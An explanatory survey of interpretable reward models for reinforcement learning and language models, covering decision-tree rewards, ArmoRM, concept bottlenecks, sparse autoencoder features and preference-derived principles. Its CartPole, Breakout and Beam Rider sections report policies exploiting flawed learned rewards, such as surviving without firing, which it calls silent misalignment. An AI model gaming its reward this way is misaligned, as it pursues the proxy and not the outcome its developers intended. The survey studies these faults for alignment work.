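Suppose a tree has three tests and four leaves, whose rewards are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The top test sends an input left with probability 0.6. Below it, the left test sends inputs left with probability 0.9, and the right test does so with probability 0.5. The probabilities of the four leaves are then 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, so the soft reward is 0.54 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.64. The hard reward is 1, the reward of the most probable leaf. If a change in the policy's behavior raises the top test's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the soft reward rises to 0.705, while the hard reward stays at 1. The soft reward therefore gives the policy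 more guidance, but a person can explain the hard reward with just two decisions.

### CartPole

In CartPole, a standard exercise, a cart slides along a track with a hinged pole on top. In Kalra and Brown's version, an episode lasts 200 steps. The true reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown recorded a policy that moved the cart at random and had a program compare the recordings by their true reward. They then fitted a tree with three tests and four leaves to 2,000 comparisons. The tree's only inputs were the cart's position and the pole's angle.

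The tree's decisions depended mostly on the pole's angle. It gave a reward of 1 when the pole was nearly upright, but it had no test for whether the cart had reached the limits of the track. When a cart moves at random, the pole usually falls long before the cart gets that far. The limits therefore rarely affected which recording was better, and the tree could hardly have learned them from the comparisons.

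Kalra and Brown then trained policies with the cart starting either near the centre, as in the recordings, or at the edge of the permitted track. The scores are average true rewards, out of 200:

| Reward used to train the policy | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, single leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

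When the cart started in its usual position, the policy trained on the single-leaf tree got a perfect score, so its performance gave no sign of a problem. But when it started at the edge, policies trained on the learned rewards balanced the pole but failed to keep the cart within the limits. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. The reward function is wrong, but the policy behaves well until conditions change.

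The neural network had the same fault. Its average of 20.7 at the edge looks a little better than the trees' scores, but a few unusually good results account for the difference. The average of the middle half of its results was 8.8. (Its weaker score from the centre is due to three training runs out of ten in which the policy seems to have forgotten what it had learned.)

Kalra and Brown report that they could see the fault in the tree before training any policy, but had to train a policy to find it in the neural network. This comparison is a bit unfair to the network, because any reward with only two inputs can be plotted as a heatmap. They plotted the tree's tests this way, and a heatmap of the network's output would presumably have shown just as clearly that position hardly mattered. A tree has a bigger advantage when there are too many inputs to plot.

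### Breakout and Beam Rider

Kalra and Brown tried decision trees on a harder problem, two Atari games in which each input was four successive video frames, or 28,224 pixel values. A small neural network made each branching decision in the tree. The training comparisons came from T-REX, an earlier project whose opaque neural reward model served as the baseline. To find out what each small network responded to, Kalra and Brown looked at the inputs it was most and least likely to send left.

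In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by hitting them. The tree's top test separated frames with many missing bricks from frames with few, and the tree rewarded missing bricks. Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree recognised the ball hitting a brick, and they count this mismatch as another silent misalignment. The tree's reward usually goes together with the true reward, because the player has to hit bricks to remove them. But the true reward comes once per hit, while the tree keeps giving reward for as long as bricks are missing. A policy that had cleared most of the wall could therefore keep collecting reward just by keeping the ball in play.

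In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. The tree gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit a ship and 0 to frames in which it had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow when a ship is destroyed, and Kalra and Brown discovered that it also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The tree had apparently associated the flash with losing a life. In several training runs, policies trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Policies trained on the T-REX reward did the same. Anyone watching the policy play would have noticed this misalignment, but the tree revealed it before Kalra and Brown had trained a policy.

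The trees' policies also scored lower than T-REX's. Kalra and Brown report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs don't distort it. On Breakout, it was 29.3 for the best tree and 48.9 for T-REX; on Beam Rider, it was 94.9 and 254.9. The ordinary average for Breakout favours the best tree, 83.5 to 58.3, but this is weak evidence because the tree's results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 130.9).

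The Atari trees are also harder to interpret than the CartPole tree. A person has to look at example frames and guess what they have in common, and frames at opposite extremes can differ in many ways. "Rewards missing bricks" is a plausible description of how a small neural network behaves, but no one can read that rule off the tree. The description therefore has to be checked against what the network does, like any explanation of an opaque model.

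### Readable or trainable

Kalra and Brown's experiments with handwritten digits show a more gradual loss of performance from making the reward function readable. An agent moved around a grid of digit images, and the true reward of each square was the value of its digit. With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three tests was enough, and heatmaps of its tests were easy to interpret. One test separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle. With all ten digits, they used a tree four levels deep, which has 15 tests and 16 leaves. The table gives the return of each policy as a percentage of the best possible.

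| Digits | Tree, soft | Tree, single leaf | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The gap was wider in predicting unseen comparisons. With ten digits, the soft tree was right 90.8% of the time and the single-leaf version 81.8%.

A tree that takes each reward from a single leaf can output only as many different rewards as it has leaves, so a four-leaf tree cannot give ten digits ten different rewards. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, but also roughly doubles the number of tests and adds a decision to every path. Kalra and Brown admit it is hard to tell exactly how their deeper tree sorts the digits.

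Soft output blends the leaf values, so the reward can fall anywhere between them instead of being limited to the value of a single leaf. The single-leaf reward also stays constant until the most probable leaf changes, and Kalra and Brown suspect it was too sparse for Atari.

The results are mixed. In CartPole, the single-leaf tree did better than the soft one. Some leaves of the Atari trees were never reached, so Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty that pushed each test to send inputs left and right equally often. This raised the best Breakout score but lowered the best Beam Rider score. Without the penalty, the single-leaf tree beat the soft tree at Breakout, 16.6 to 12.8. The soft output produced the best tree score in both games, but two games with very noisy results are limited evidence. Kalra and Brown leave a proper study of tree depth to future work.

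### What the evidence supports

Readability exposed these errors but did not prevent them. In CartPole and Beam Rider, the neural networks trained on the same comparisons went wrong in the same way, which suggests that the data were the main cause. Even a small tree can learn spurious rules. Bewley and colleagues cite Tien and colleagues for the finding that larger models are at greater risk of causal confusion, but the CartPole tree showed it with only three tests.

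Kalra and Brown call their tree "a kind of alignment debugger tool", but they could tell that a test was missing because they already knew that CartPole's true reward depended on position. Someone who did not know about the track's limits would have seen a tidy tree that rewarded upright poles. These experiments did not test whether people who do not know the true reward find such errors, and they do not show how many errors the researchers overlooked.

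These are early results, and later work has taken different approaches. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites the possible loss of performance as a reason to keep neural reward functions and explain them afterwards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses weighted sums instead of trees. It derives measurable outcomes from a description of the task and selects a small set that causally represents the task's objectives before fitting the weights to preferences. This should help with causal confusion if the person or program choosing the outcomes understands the task. The method would have included the cart's position if the description had mentioned the track.

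Trees have also been applied to language models. Li (2025) fitted three-level trees to the choices that people and models made between pairs of responses, using human ratings of each response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The trees for people and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tested helpfulness first. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, tested verbosity first, which suggests that the model favoured longer answers in a way that people did not.

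Li then built a reward model by retraining the last layer of a 27-billion-parameter neural reward model to predict the five ratings and adding a decision tree on top. It scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, against 94.3 for the original. Readability evidently did not hurt the score, but the new model had also learned from additional human ratings and choices, so the gain may not come from the tree. The tree is also only the last step, and the opaque network still determines what counts as helpful. The tree's first test checks which response has the higher predicted helpfulness, with thresholds as small as 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 4.

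## Do named scores explain what a language reward model rewards?

Most readable reward models for language have the same weakness as Li's decision tree. Anyone can check the rule that combines the named scores, but a neural network produces the scores, and checking that a score called "honesty" measures honesty is much harder. Some developers choose the names first and train the scores to match ratings, while others let training produce the scores and name them afterwards.

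### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced the reward model ArmoRM with an example of the bias they hoped to catch. In the example, 40% of a response's high score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. Anyone who could see these shares would notice the bias towards length and could make the score depend on helpfulness alone.

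They started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, which most of them had helped to fit to comparisons in earlier work, and froze it. They then added a layer that computes 19 scores, each a weighted sum of the frozen network's internal numbers for a prompt and response. They chose the weights in these sums to minimise

sum over the scores of (predicted rating − given rating)²

The ratings came from eight datasets. In one, HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and honesty. Other scores concern safety or code quality. Ratings contain information that comparisons lack, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gives the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3.

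Most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a reward built from them would have favoured long responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each score has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback.

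A second network, the gating network, reads the prompt and sets the weights, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

reward = g₁ × corrected score₁ + … + g₁₉ × corrected score₁₉

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network on ten sets of comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and left everything else fixed.

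Suppose the gating network puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on correctness, and λ is 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.5 for correctness. A response scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for verbosity. The corrected scores are 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545. Verbosity therefore has an overall weight of −(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) = −0.57, although the gating network never outputs a negative weight.

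Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, which counts how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They also tried a version with one fixed set of weights for all prompts. (The overall score includes some older test sets at half weight.)

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8-billion-parameter model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
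| 19 scores, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| 19 scores, gating network | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

In 2024 this was an impressive result, almost level with that of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. By 2025, several models of ArmoRM's size scored higher than it on the harder RewardBench 2. But most of ArmoRM's improvement over the original model came from its least readable part, the gating network. Named scores with fixed weights, which would fit on one page, gained 1.3 points, and the gating network added another 4.1. A person can read the weights the gating network outputs for a prompt but not why it outputs them. The network that produces the 19 scores is just as opaque.

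The benchmark also measures accuracy, not interpretability. Its results are evidence of fit, and perhaps of some faithfulness where the test pairs differ from the training data. They provide no evidence that each score measures the quality it is named after, because ArmoRM would get the same result if someone swapped the labels "honesty" and "coherence".

In an example that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with the model, the prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful" and the response is a list of words. The largest weight is on code complexity (0.199), followed by verbosity (−0.109) and instruction following (0.079). This breakdown describes the arithmetic accurately, but knowing that code complexity mattered most explains very little about why the response got its reward.

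The training data are a likely explanation. Each response had ratings from only one of the datasets, and the fitting procedure ignored missing ratings. The code complexity score was therefore fitted to answers about code, so its value for a list of synonyms was not based on any human judgement. The gating network could still learn to use that value if it helped predict people's choices. The HelpSteer scores were much more accurate for the same response. Annotators rated the five qualities 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

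Overlap between the scores makes the weights even harder to interpret. ArmoRM has separate helpfulness scores from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, because the two datasets used different judges and instructions. HelpSteer's correctness score is also close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) observes that better responses tend to improve on several such qualities at once. When scores rise together, many different weightings will predict the same choices almost equally well, as with length and thoroughness.

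The correction for verbosity could also go too far. Some answers are longer and better because they contain more, and forcing the correlation to zero removes this relationship along with the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar overshoot in newer reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses. Some of these models preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. ArmoRM's correction works differently, so this is only a warning, but a weight of −0.109 on verbosity does not show that people disliked long answers to that prompt, because the weight depends on an average over a whole dataset.

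### Testing whether scores deserve their names

Laguna and colleagues criticised ArmoRM for repeating concepts, for collecting ratings unevenly from different datasets, and for not evaluating the individual scores. Like ArmoRM, their concept bottleneck model calculates the reward as a weighted sum of scores, with weights that a network sets for each prompt. It differs mainly in how they trained the scores. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses from UltraFeedback on ten concepts, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and readability, so all the labels came from one judge and one dataset. For each concept, the model predicts a range of likely values instead of a single number. They trained it to predict the concept labels and the overall preferences together, with equal importance.

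Since labels are expensive, they also compared rules for choosing which concept label to request next. The best rule requested the label that was expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. With this rule, concept accuracy (the share of GPT-4o's labels that the model predicts correctly) rose faster than with random requests. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every rule.

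Measuring concept accuracy improves on testing only the final reward because it provides evidence about fidelity. But GPT-4o's idea of honesty may differ from that of the people whose preferences matter. UltraFeedback's overall preferences also come from AI ratings, so neither measure tests faithfulness to human preferences.

If models with better and worse concept scores predict overall preferences equally well, then accurate predictions are poor evidence that the concepts are right.

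### Concept leakage

Even accurate concept scores can carry information that their names do not mention. Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. If I(A; B) is the amount of information that A gives about B, a score leaks when

I(predicted score; outcome) > I(true concept; outcome)

The score gives more information about the outcome than the concept itself would. A score can also leak information about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

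The same thing could happen in a reward model. Suppose coherence is the only named concept, but people also like a friendly tone. In two comparisons, response A is more coherent than response B by the same amount. People choose A 90% of the time when it is also friendlier, but 60% of the time when it is curt. If A's "coherence" score is higher than B's by 2.2 in the friendly case and by 0.4 in the curt case, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both percentages correctly. The score also has perfect concept accuracy, because it ranks A as more coherent both times. But the difference between 2.2 and 0.4 comes entirely from tone. Training a score to predict preferences encourages this whenever the list of concepts omits something people care about.

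A developer who relied on such a score would see a positive weight on coherence and approve the reward model. A policy could then raise its coherence score by becoming friendlier, without becoming more coherent.

Most of the direct evidence about leakage comes from image classifiers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests. The first retrains the classifier with concept labels shuffled so they no longer match the images. If accuracy stays high, the scores must carry information that the labels did not supply. The second replaces the predicted scores with the true concepts, and accuracy drops if the classifier relied on anything else. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its last layer uses information in the exact size of each score. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

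This suggests that leakage is avoidable, but also that reward models are at risk, since their scores are usually continuous. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined the internal numbers behind the scores of bird-image classifiers. In one design, predictions from the internal numbers were correct 5.3 percentage points more often than predictions from the visible concept scores, and 16.3 points more often in a harder setting.

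*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that perform similarly but leak different amounts, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to detect leakage. A low leakage measurement can also mislead. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), ECBM leaked almost nothing, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The design that leaked most, ProbCBM, treats concepts as uncertain, as Laguna and colleagues' model does, but each leakage figure comes from a single training run.

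Laguna and colleagues noticed a different kind of leakage. When they used internal representations from language models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during training, the concepts were already strongly correlated and the concept labels brought no improvement. They used Llama 2 for their main experiments because Meta had released it before the dataset existed. The same concern applies to ArmoRM because its frozen network was already a reward model.

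### Naming features after the fact

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, does without ratings of separate qualities. Its reward model, SARM, uses the numbers in the middle layer of a Llama 3 model at the end of a sentence. The sparse autoencoder expands these numbers into a much longer list of features and then tries to recover the original numbers:

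features = the k largest values of W × (numbers − b), with the rest set to 0

reconstruction = V × features + b

Training on 50 million pieces of web text adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. This limit is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing.

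The researchers then removed the upper half of the language model and gave each feature a weight:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

Here z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. They fitted the weights to about 80,000 comparisons while also adjusting the lower half of the language model. Finally, they had GPT-4o describe what the passages that activated each feature had in common.

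Some results look sensible. A feature that GPT-4o associated with harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. Other names fit more loosely. The "ethical considerations" feature activates on an offer to answer any other questions, and a sentence about how an approach "promotes code reusability and modularity" illustrates both the programming feature and one called "general advice". The researchers acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts, and some features activate too rarely to be named.

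Reward training may also have changed what the features mean, because it changed the layers that feed the autoencoder while the autoencoder stayed fixed. GPT-4o named the features after this training, so the names can reflect some change in meaning. However, the lower layers could have learned to send information about preferences through any feature with a useful weight, which would be another form of concept leakage.

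To test whether changing a weight has the intended effect, the researchers chose the feature most associated with good responses to safety prompts in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. In a different dataset, the rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose, while the other rewards barely changed. Part of this result is guaranteed by arithmetic. If the feature's activation is 3 and its weight rises by 0.001, the reward must rise by 0.003, and the reward can't change where the feature is inactive. The experiment added evidence that the feature was active on the right responses in new data. This supports the accuracy of one feature's name, and the researchers chose that feature because it looked promising. It does not show that a policy trained on the new reward would be safer.

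On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a strong conventional model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Its score fell to 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, so the learned features improved accuracy. As with ArmoRM, these results show how well the model matches preference judgments, not whether its features are named correctly.

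In SARM, the whole reward passes through the features, which is a clear advantage over applying a sparse autoencoder to a finished reward model. In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used the latter approach on a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward. Removing four features related to the phrase lowered the reward again, but often not all the way, so something outside those features also contributed. *reward-lens* reports a broader problem of this kind in two widely used reward models, where a component's apparent contribution did not predict how much it mattered when researchers intervened.

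### Experts that learn from preferences

Reward models like SARM learn their features separately from the reward. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object that a feature learned this way can help reconstruct web text without having anything to do with which answers people prefer. They also object that these models usually give a feature the same weight for every prompt. *SparseRM* (2025) partly addresses the first objection by selecting preference-related features before fitting a small reward layer to them.

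Wang, Mu and colleagues instead learn the parts of the reward from preference data directly. Their model has several "experts", each of which gives a response its own score, and a router that reads the prompt and weights the experts:

reward = π₁ × score₁ + … + πₖ × scoreₖ

This resembles ArmoRM, except that the experts have no preassigned attributes to measure. Ordinary training of this kind produces experts that behave almost identically, so Wang, Mu and colleagues added penalties that push the router to use few experts for each prompt but all of them about equally overall, and that push the experts' outputs to differ.

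They first tried this on Reddit questions from four known categories, without telling the model the categories. With the penalties, the five experts covered all four categories, and 85% of the prompts most strongly routed to an expert belonged to its main category, compared with 61% without the penalties. For example, a question about crushing garlic before cooking went mostly to the cooking expert. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2% with the penalties.

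On a larger and more varied set of preferences, one language model described each of 20 experts from the prompts with the highest routing weights for that expert. Another language model judged which new prompts matched each description. "Description fidelity" is the correlation between these judgements and the actual routing weights.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Description fidelity |
|---|---|---|
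| One ordinary score | 83.5% | – |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| Experts, ordinary training | 84.8% | 0.29 |
| Experts with penalties | 83.8% | 0.38 |

The penalties made the experts easier to describe but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A correlation of 0.38 is still weak, since its square is 0.14, which means a typical description accounts for about a seventh of the variation in the weights. For one expert, supposedly concerned with technical advice, the correlation was −0.19. The comparison with SARM is also uneven, because SARM's features concern responses, and a quality of an answer is probably harder to recognise than a maths problem.

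The bigger limitation is that these descriptions explain when the model uses an expert but not what the expert rewards. "Asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" describes a type of prompt, and the expert used for it could reward correct proofs, neat formatting or confident conclusions.

In August 2026, much the same group addressed this problem. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, describe each expert from the pairs of responses where it makes the largest difference to the reward:

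contribution = routing weight × (expert's score for A − expert's score for B)

The new descriptions cover responses as well as prompts. For example, one expert rewards correcting false premises, and another scores "broad, tangential exposition" above direct answers. Description fidelity was 0.36 on the same data, against 0.26 for the earlier method and 0.06 for SARM. These figures use a slightly different correlation from those in the table. Three of the 20 experts have the same description, exact adherence to format, so separate experts do not always represent distinct reasons.

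Wang, Mu and colleagues also checked how the experts affected the model's choices. On the pairs where an expert contributed most, it agreed with the whole model 97% of the time, but removing it changed the choice in only 1.3% of those pairs, or 7.2% in a similar experiment on Reddit data. The remaining experts would have made the same choice in nearly all cases, so the high agreement doesn't show that the expert determined the choice. The expert that prefers tangential answers may therefore be a serious fault or may hardly matter, and we can't tell which from its description alone. Wang, Mu and colleagues caution that their measures cannot show that a description is complete or the only one possible.

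Named parts should be useful for changing a reward as well as reading it, but the sparse experts adapted better than ArmoRM, the only model tested whose scores had names chosen in advance. Wang, Mu and colleagues gave several models 50 examples of a new preference, such as humour or scientific rigour, and adjusted only the weights. Averaged over seven such preferences, accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points for the sparse experts, to 72.1%, and by 15.3 points for SARM. ArmoRM gained 0.6 points and ended at 42.9%, perhaps partly because none of its 19 scores is about humour.

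They then trained policies on two of the adjusted rewards. A language model judge preferred the new policy for creativity in 53.0% of 200 cases, and a policy trained on the unadjusted reward in 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. With so few cases, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

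## How much of people's choices can a short readable description predict?

Researchers can also describe the preference data directly and measure how well the description predicts people's choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for widely used datasets, describing each with 32 features. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an opaque reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on one dataset to 30% on another.

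### From differences to preferences

Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to represent the meaning of each response in a pair as a list of 1,536 numbers. They subtract one response's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature for emojis, for example, is positive when response A uses more of them, negative when B does, and zero when the two don't differ in this way.

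Movva and colleagues then name each feature by giving GPT-5 five pairs in which it is strongly active and having GPT-5 generate a short phrase for the difference between the responses. To check the phrase, a smaller model labels which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. They keep the name only if these labels correlate with the feature's actual values more than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 names passed.

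Finally, they fit a formula to people's choices for each feature:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)))

If b is positive, people tended to choose the response with more of the feature when the two were equally long. Without the length term, b would also reflect people's preference for long answers whenever the feature makes responses longer.

The first two steps find how the responses differ, and only the last step uses people's choices. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences, and the ones that predict choices expressed preferences. If both responses in every pair use emojis, the choices can't show whether people like emojis. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models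 and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment. A developer can find out which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to compare the responses.

### How well the features predict choices

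Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them together to predict people's choices and measuring the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability in a random pair where people chose A than in a random pair where they chose B. Suppose people chose A in three pairs, for which the model gave A probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and chose B in two pairs, for which it gave A 0.5 and 0.2. Comparing each of the three with each of the two makes six comparisons, and the pair where people chose A has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

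The table compares the features with two opaque alternatives: a similar formula that uses all 1,536 numbers from the embedding model, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same kind of choices. The last column gives the features' gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | Readable features | All 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
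| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Making the features readable accounts for only about a third of the average gap. About 0.03 of the gap comes from reducing 1,536 unreadable numbers to 32 features, and about 0.06 is the reward model's lead over the unreadable numbers. The reward model processes the whole text and can combine information from it in complicated ways, whereas the formula only adds up weighted numbers.

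However, these results overstate how much the written phrases can predict, because the formula uses the exact value of each feature. The average correlation between those values and judgements made from the phrases was only 0.33. Someone with only the phrases and weights would presumably predict choices less accurately than the formula does.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because people might choose mainly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. That is reasonable for a study of subjective preferences, but the features would probably do worse relative to a reward model on a full mixture of questions.

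Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when it used four random inactive features instead. For example, one annotator wrote that a list format made a bicycle route easier to understand, and an active feature concerned lists. The high rate for random features suggests that many matches are loose, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. As with Hoffman's judges, a match does not prove that the feature caused the choice.

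### What the features revealed

Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two language models. The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found there was against refusals, which lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

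Movva and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), while other abilities stayed about the same. The readable description helped by leading the researchers to a specific fault in specific pairs. But they still had to decide whether to train on the preference it revealed, and overruling Arena's users made the new reward model less faithful to those users' preferences.

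Preferences also conflicted across datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators disliked most. Developers often combine such datasets, and a single reward model trained on the mixture may learn an average of these preferences that no group holds.

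One result from Community Alignment shows how easily a reader could misinterpret a weight. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The response pairs suggest that people disliked the irrelevance of these mentions, rather than being hostile to the environment. For instance, when someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of sustainability. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

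Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. They recommend treating each description as a starting point and reading the pairs behind it.

### Written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses choices into rules without a sparse autoencoder. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply each remaining rule to the training comparisons. It discards rules that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices. The best few rules, usually five, become a "constitution", which a language model uses to predict new choices.

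One experiment tested a constitution, a short readable description of people's preferences, on AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons of responses to everyday instructions. The constitution was written from 65 comparisons and tested on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with people 68.5% of the time when it followed the constitution and 72.6% when it had none. A small reward model tuned on the same data scored 69.2%. GPT-4o's agreement with people when it followed the constitution therefore probably came mostly from what it already knew about their tastes.

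To see what the principles contributed, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice and wrote new constitutions. GPT-4o agreed with 26.9% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66.4% with one, so the principles did carry information. But simply reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have scored higher, at 72.3%. They suspect that a few contrary principles can give the model an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgement even on comparisons that the principles don't cover. If so, a constitution can predict choices well without describing most of the reasons for them.

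Findeis and colleagues also warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval data, the constitution included a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses, though annotators probably did not follow it consciously. Findeis and colleagues still think such a principle is worth investigating, because a reward model could learn the same preference from the data.

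Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using the top ten features or principles for each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices after controlling for the others, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles for Arena mentioned the preference for unsafe answers. The principles tended to be broader, for example that a response should answer the question directly with specifics. Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods can complement each other.

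A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose a constitution favours responses that are accurate, concise and friendly. Response A is more accurate, while response B is more concise and friendlier. A majority vote of the principles chooses B, but a judge who puts accuracy first chooses A. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with a language model's judgement on three datasets, using six language model setups. Given the same principles, the two methods made the same choice only 73% of the time. The language model predicted people's choices correctly 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote 60.7%.

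The principles' wording is also open to interpretation. When two different language models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues got better results by discarding weak principles early and rewriting others using examples where they failed. The majority vote then reached 64.6%, almost the same as the language model's 65.5%. This is encouraging because anyone can follow a vote, whereas nothing fixes how a language model weights the principles. Both methods still got about a third of the choices wrong.

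### Formulas built by hand

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, skipped the preference data and wrote a reward function themselves. For open-ended questions, it is

reward = (number of words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are distinct) × (relevance to the question)

Suppose a 200-word answer has a distinct share of 0.9 and a relevance of 1. Its reward is 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. A rambling 400-word answer with a distinct share of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.8 gets 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. Length alone would have ranked the rambling answer first. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films a series has, the formula replaces length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 sorts the questions into the two kinds.

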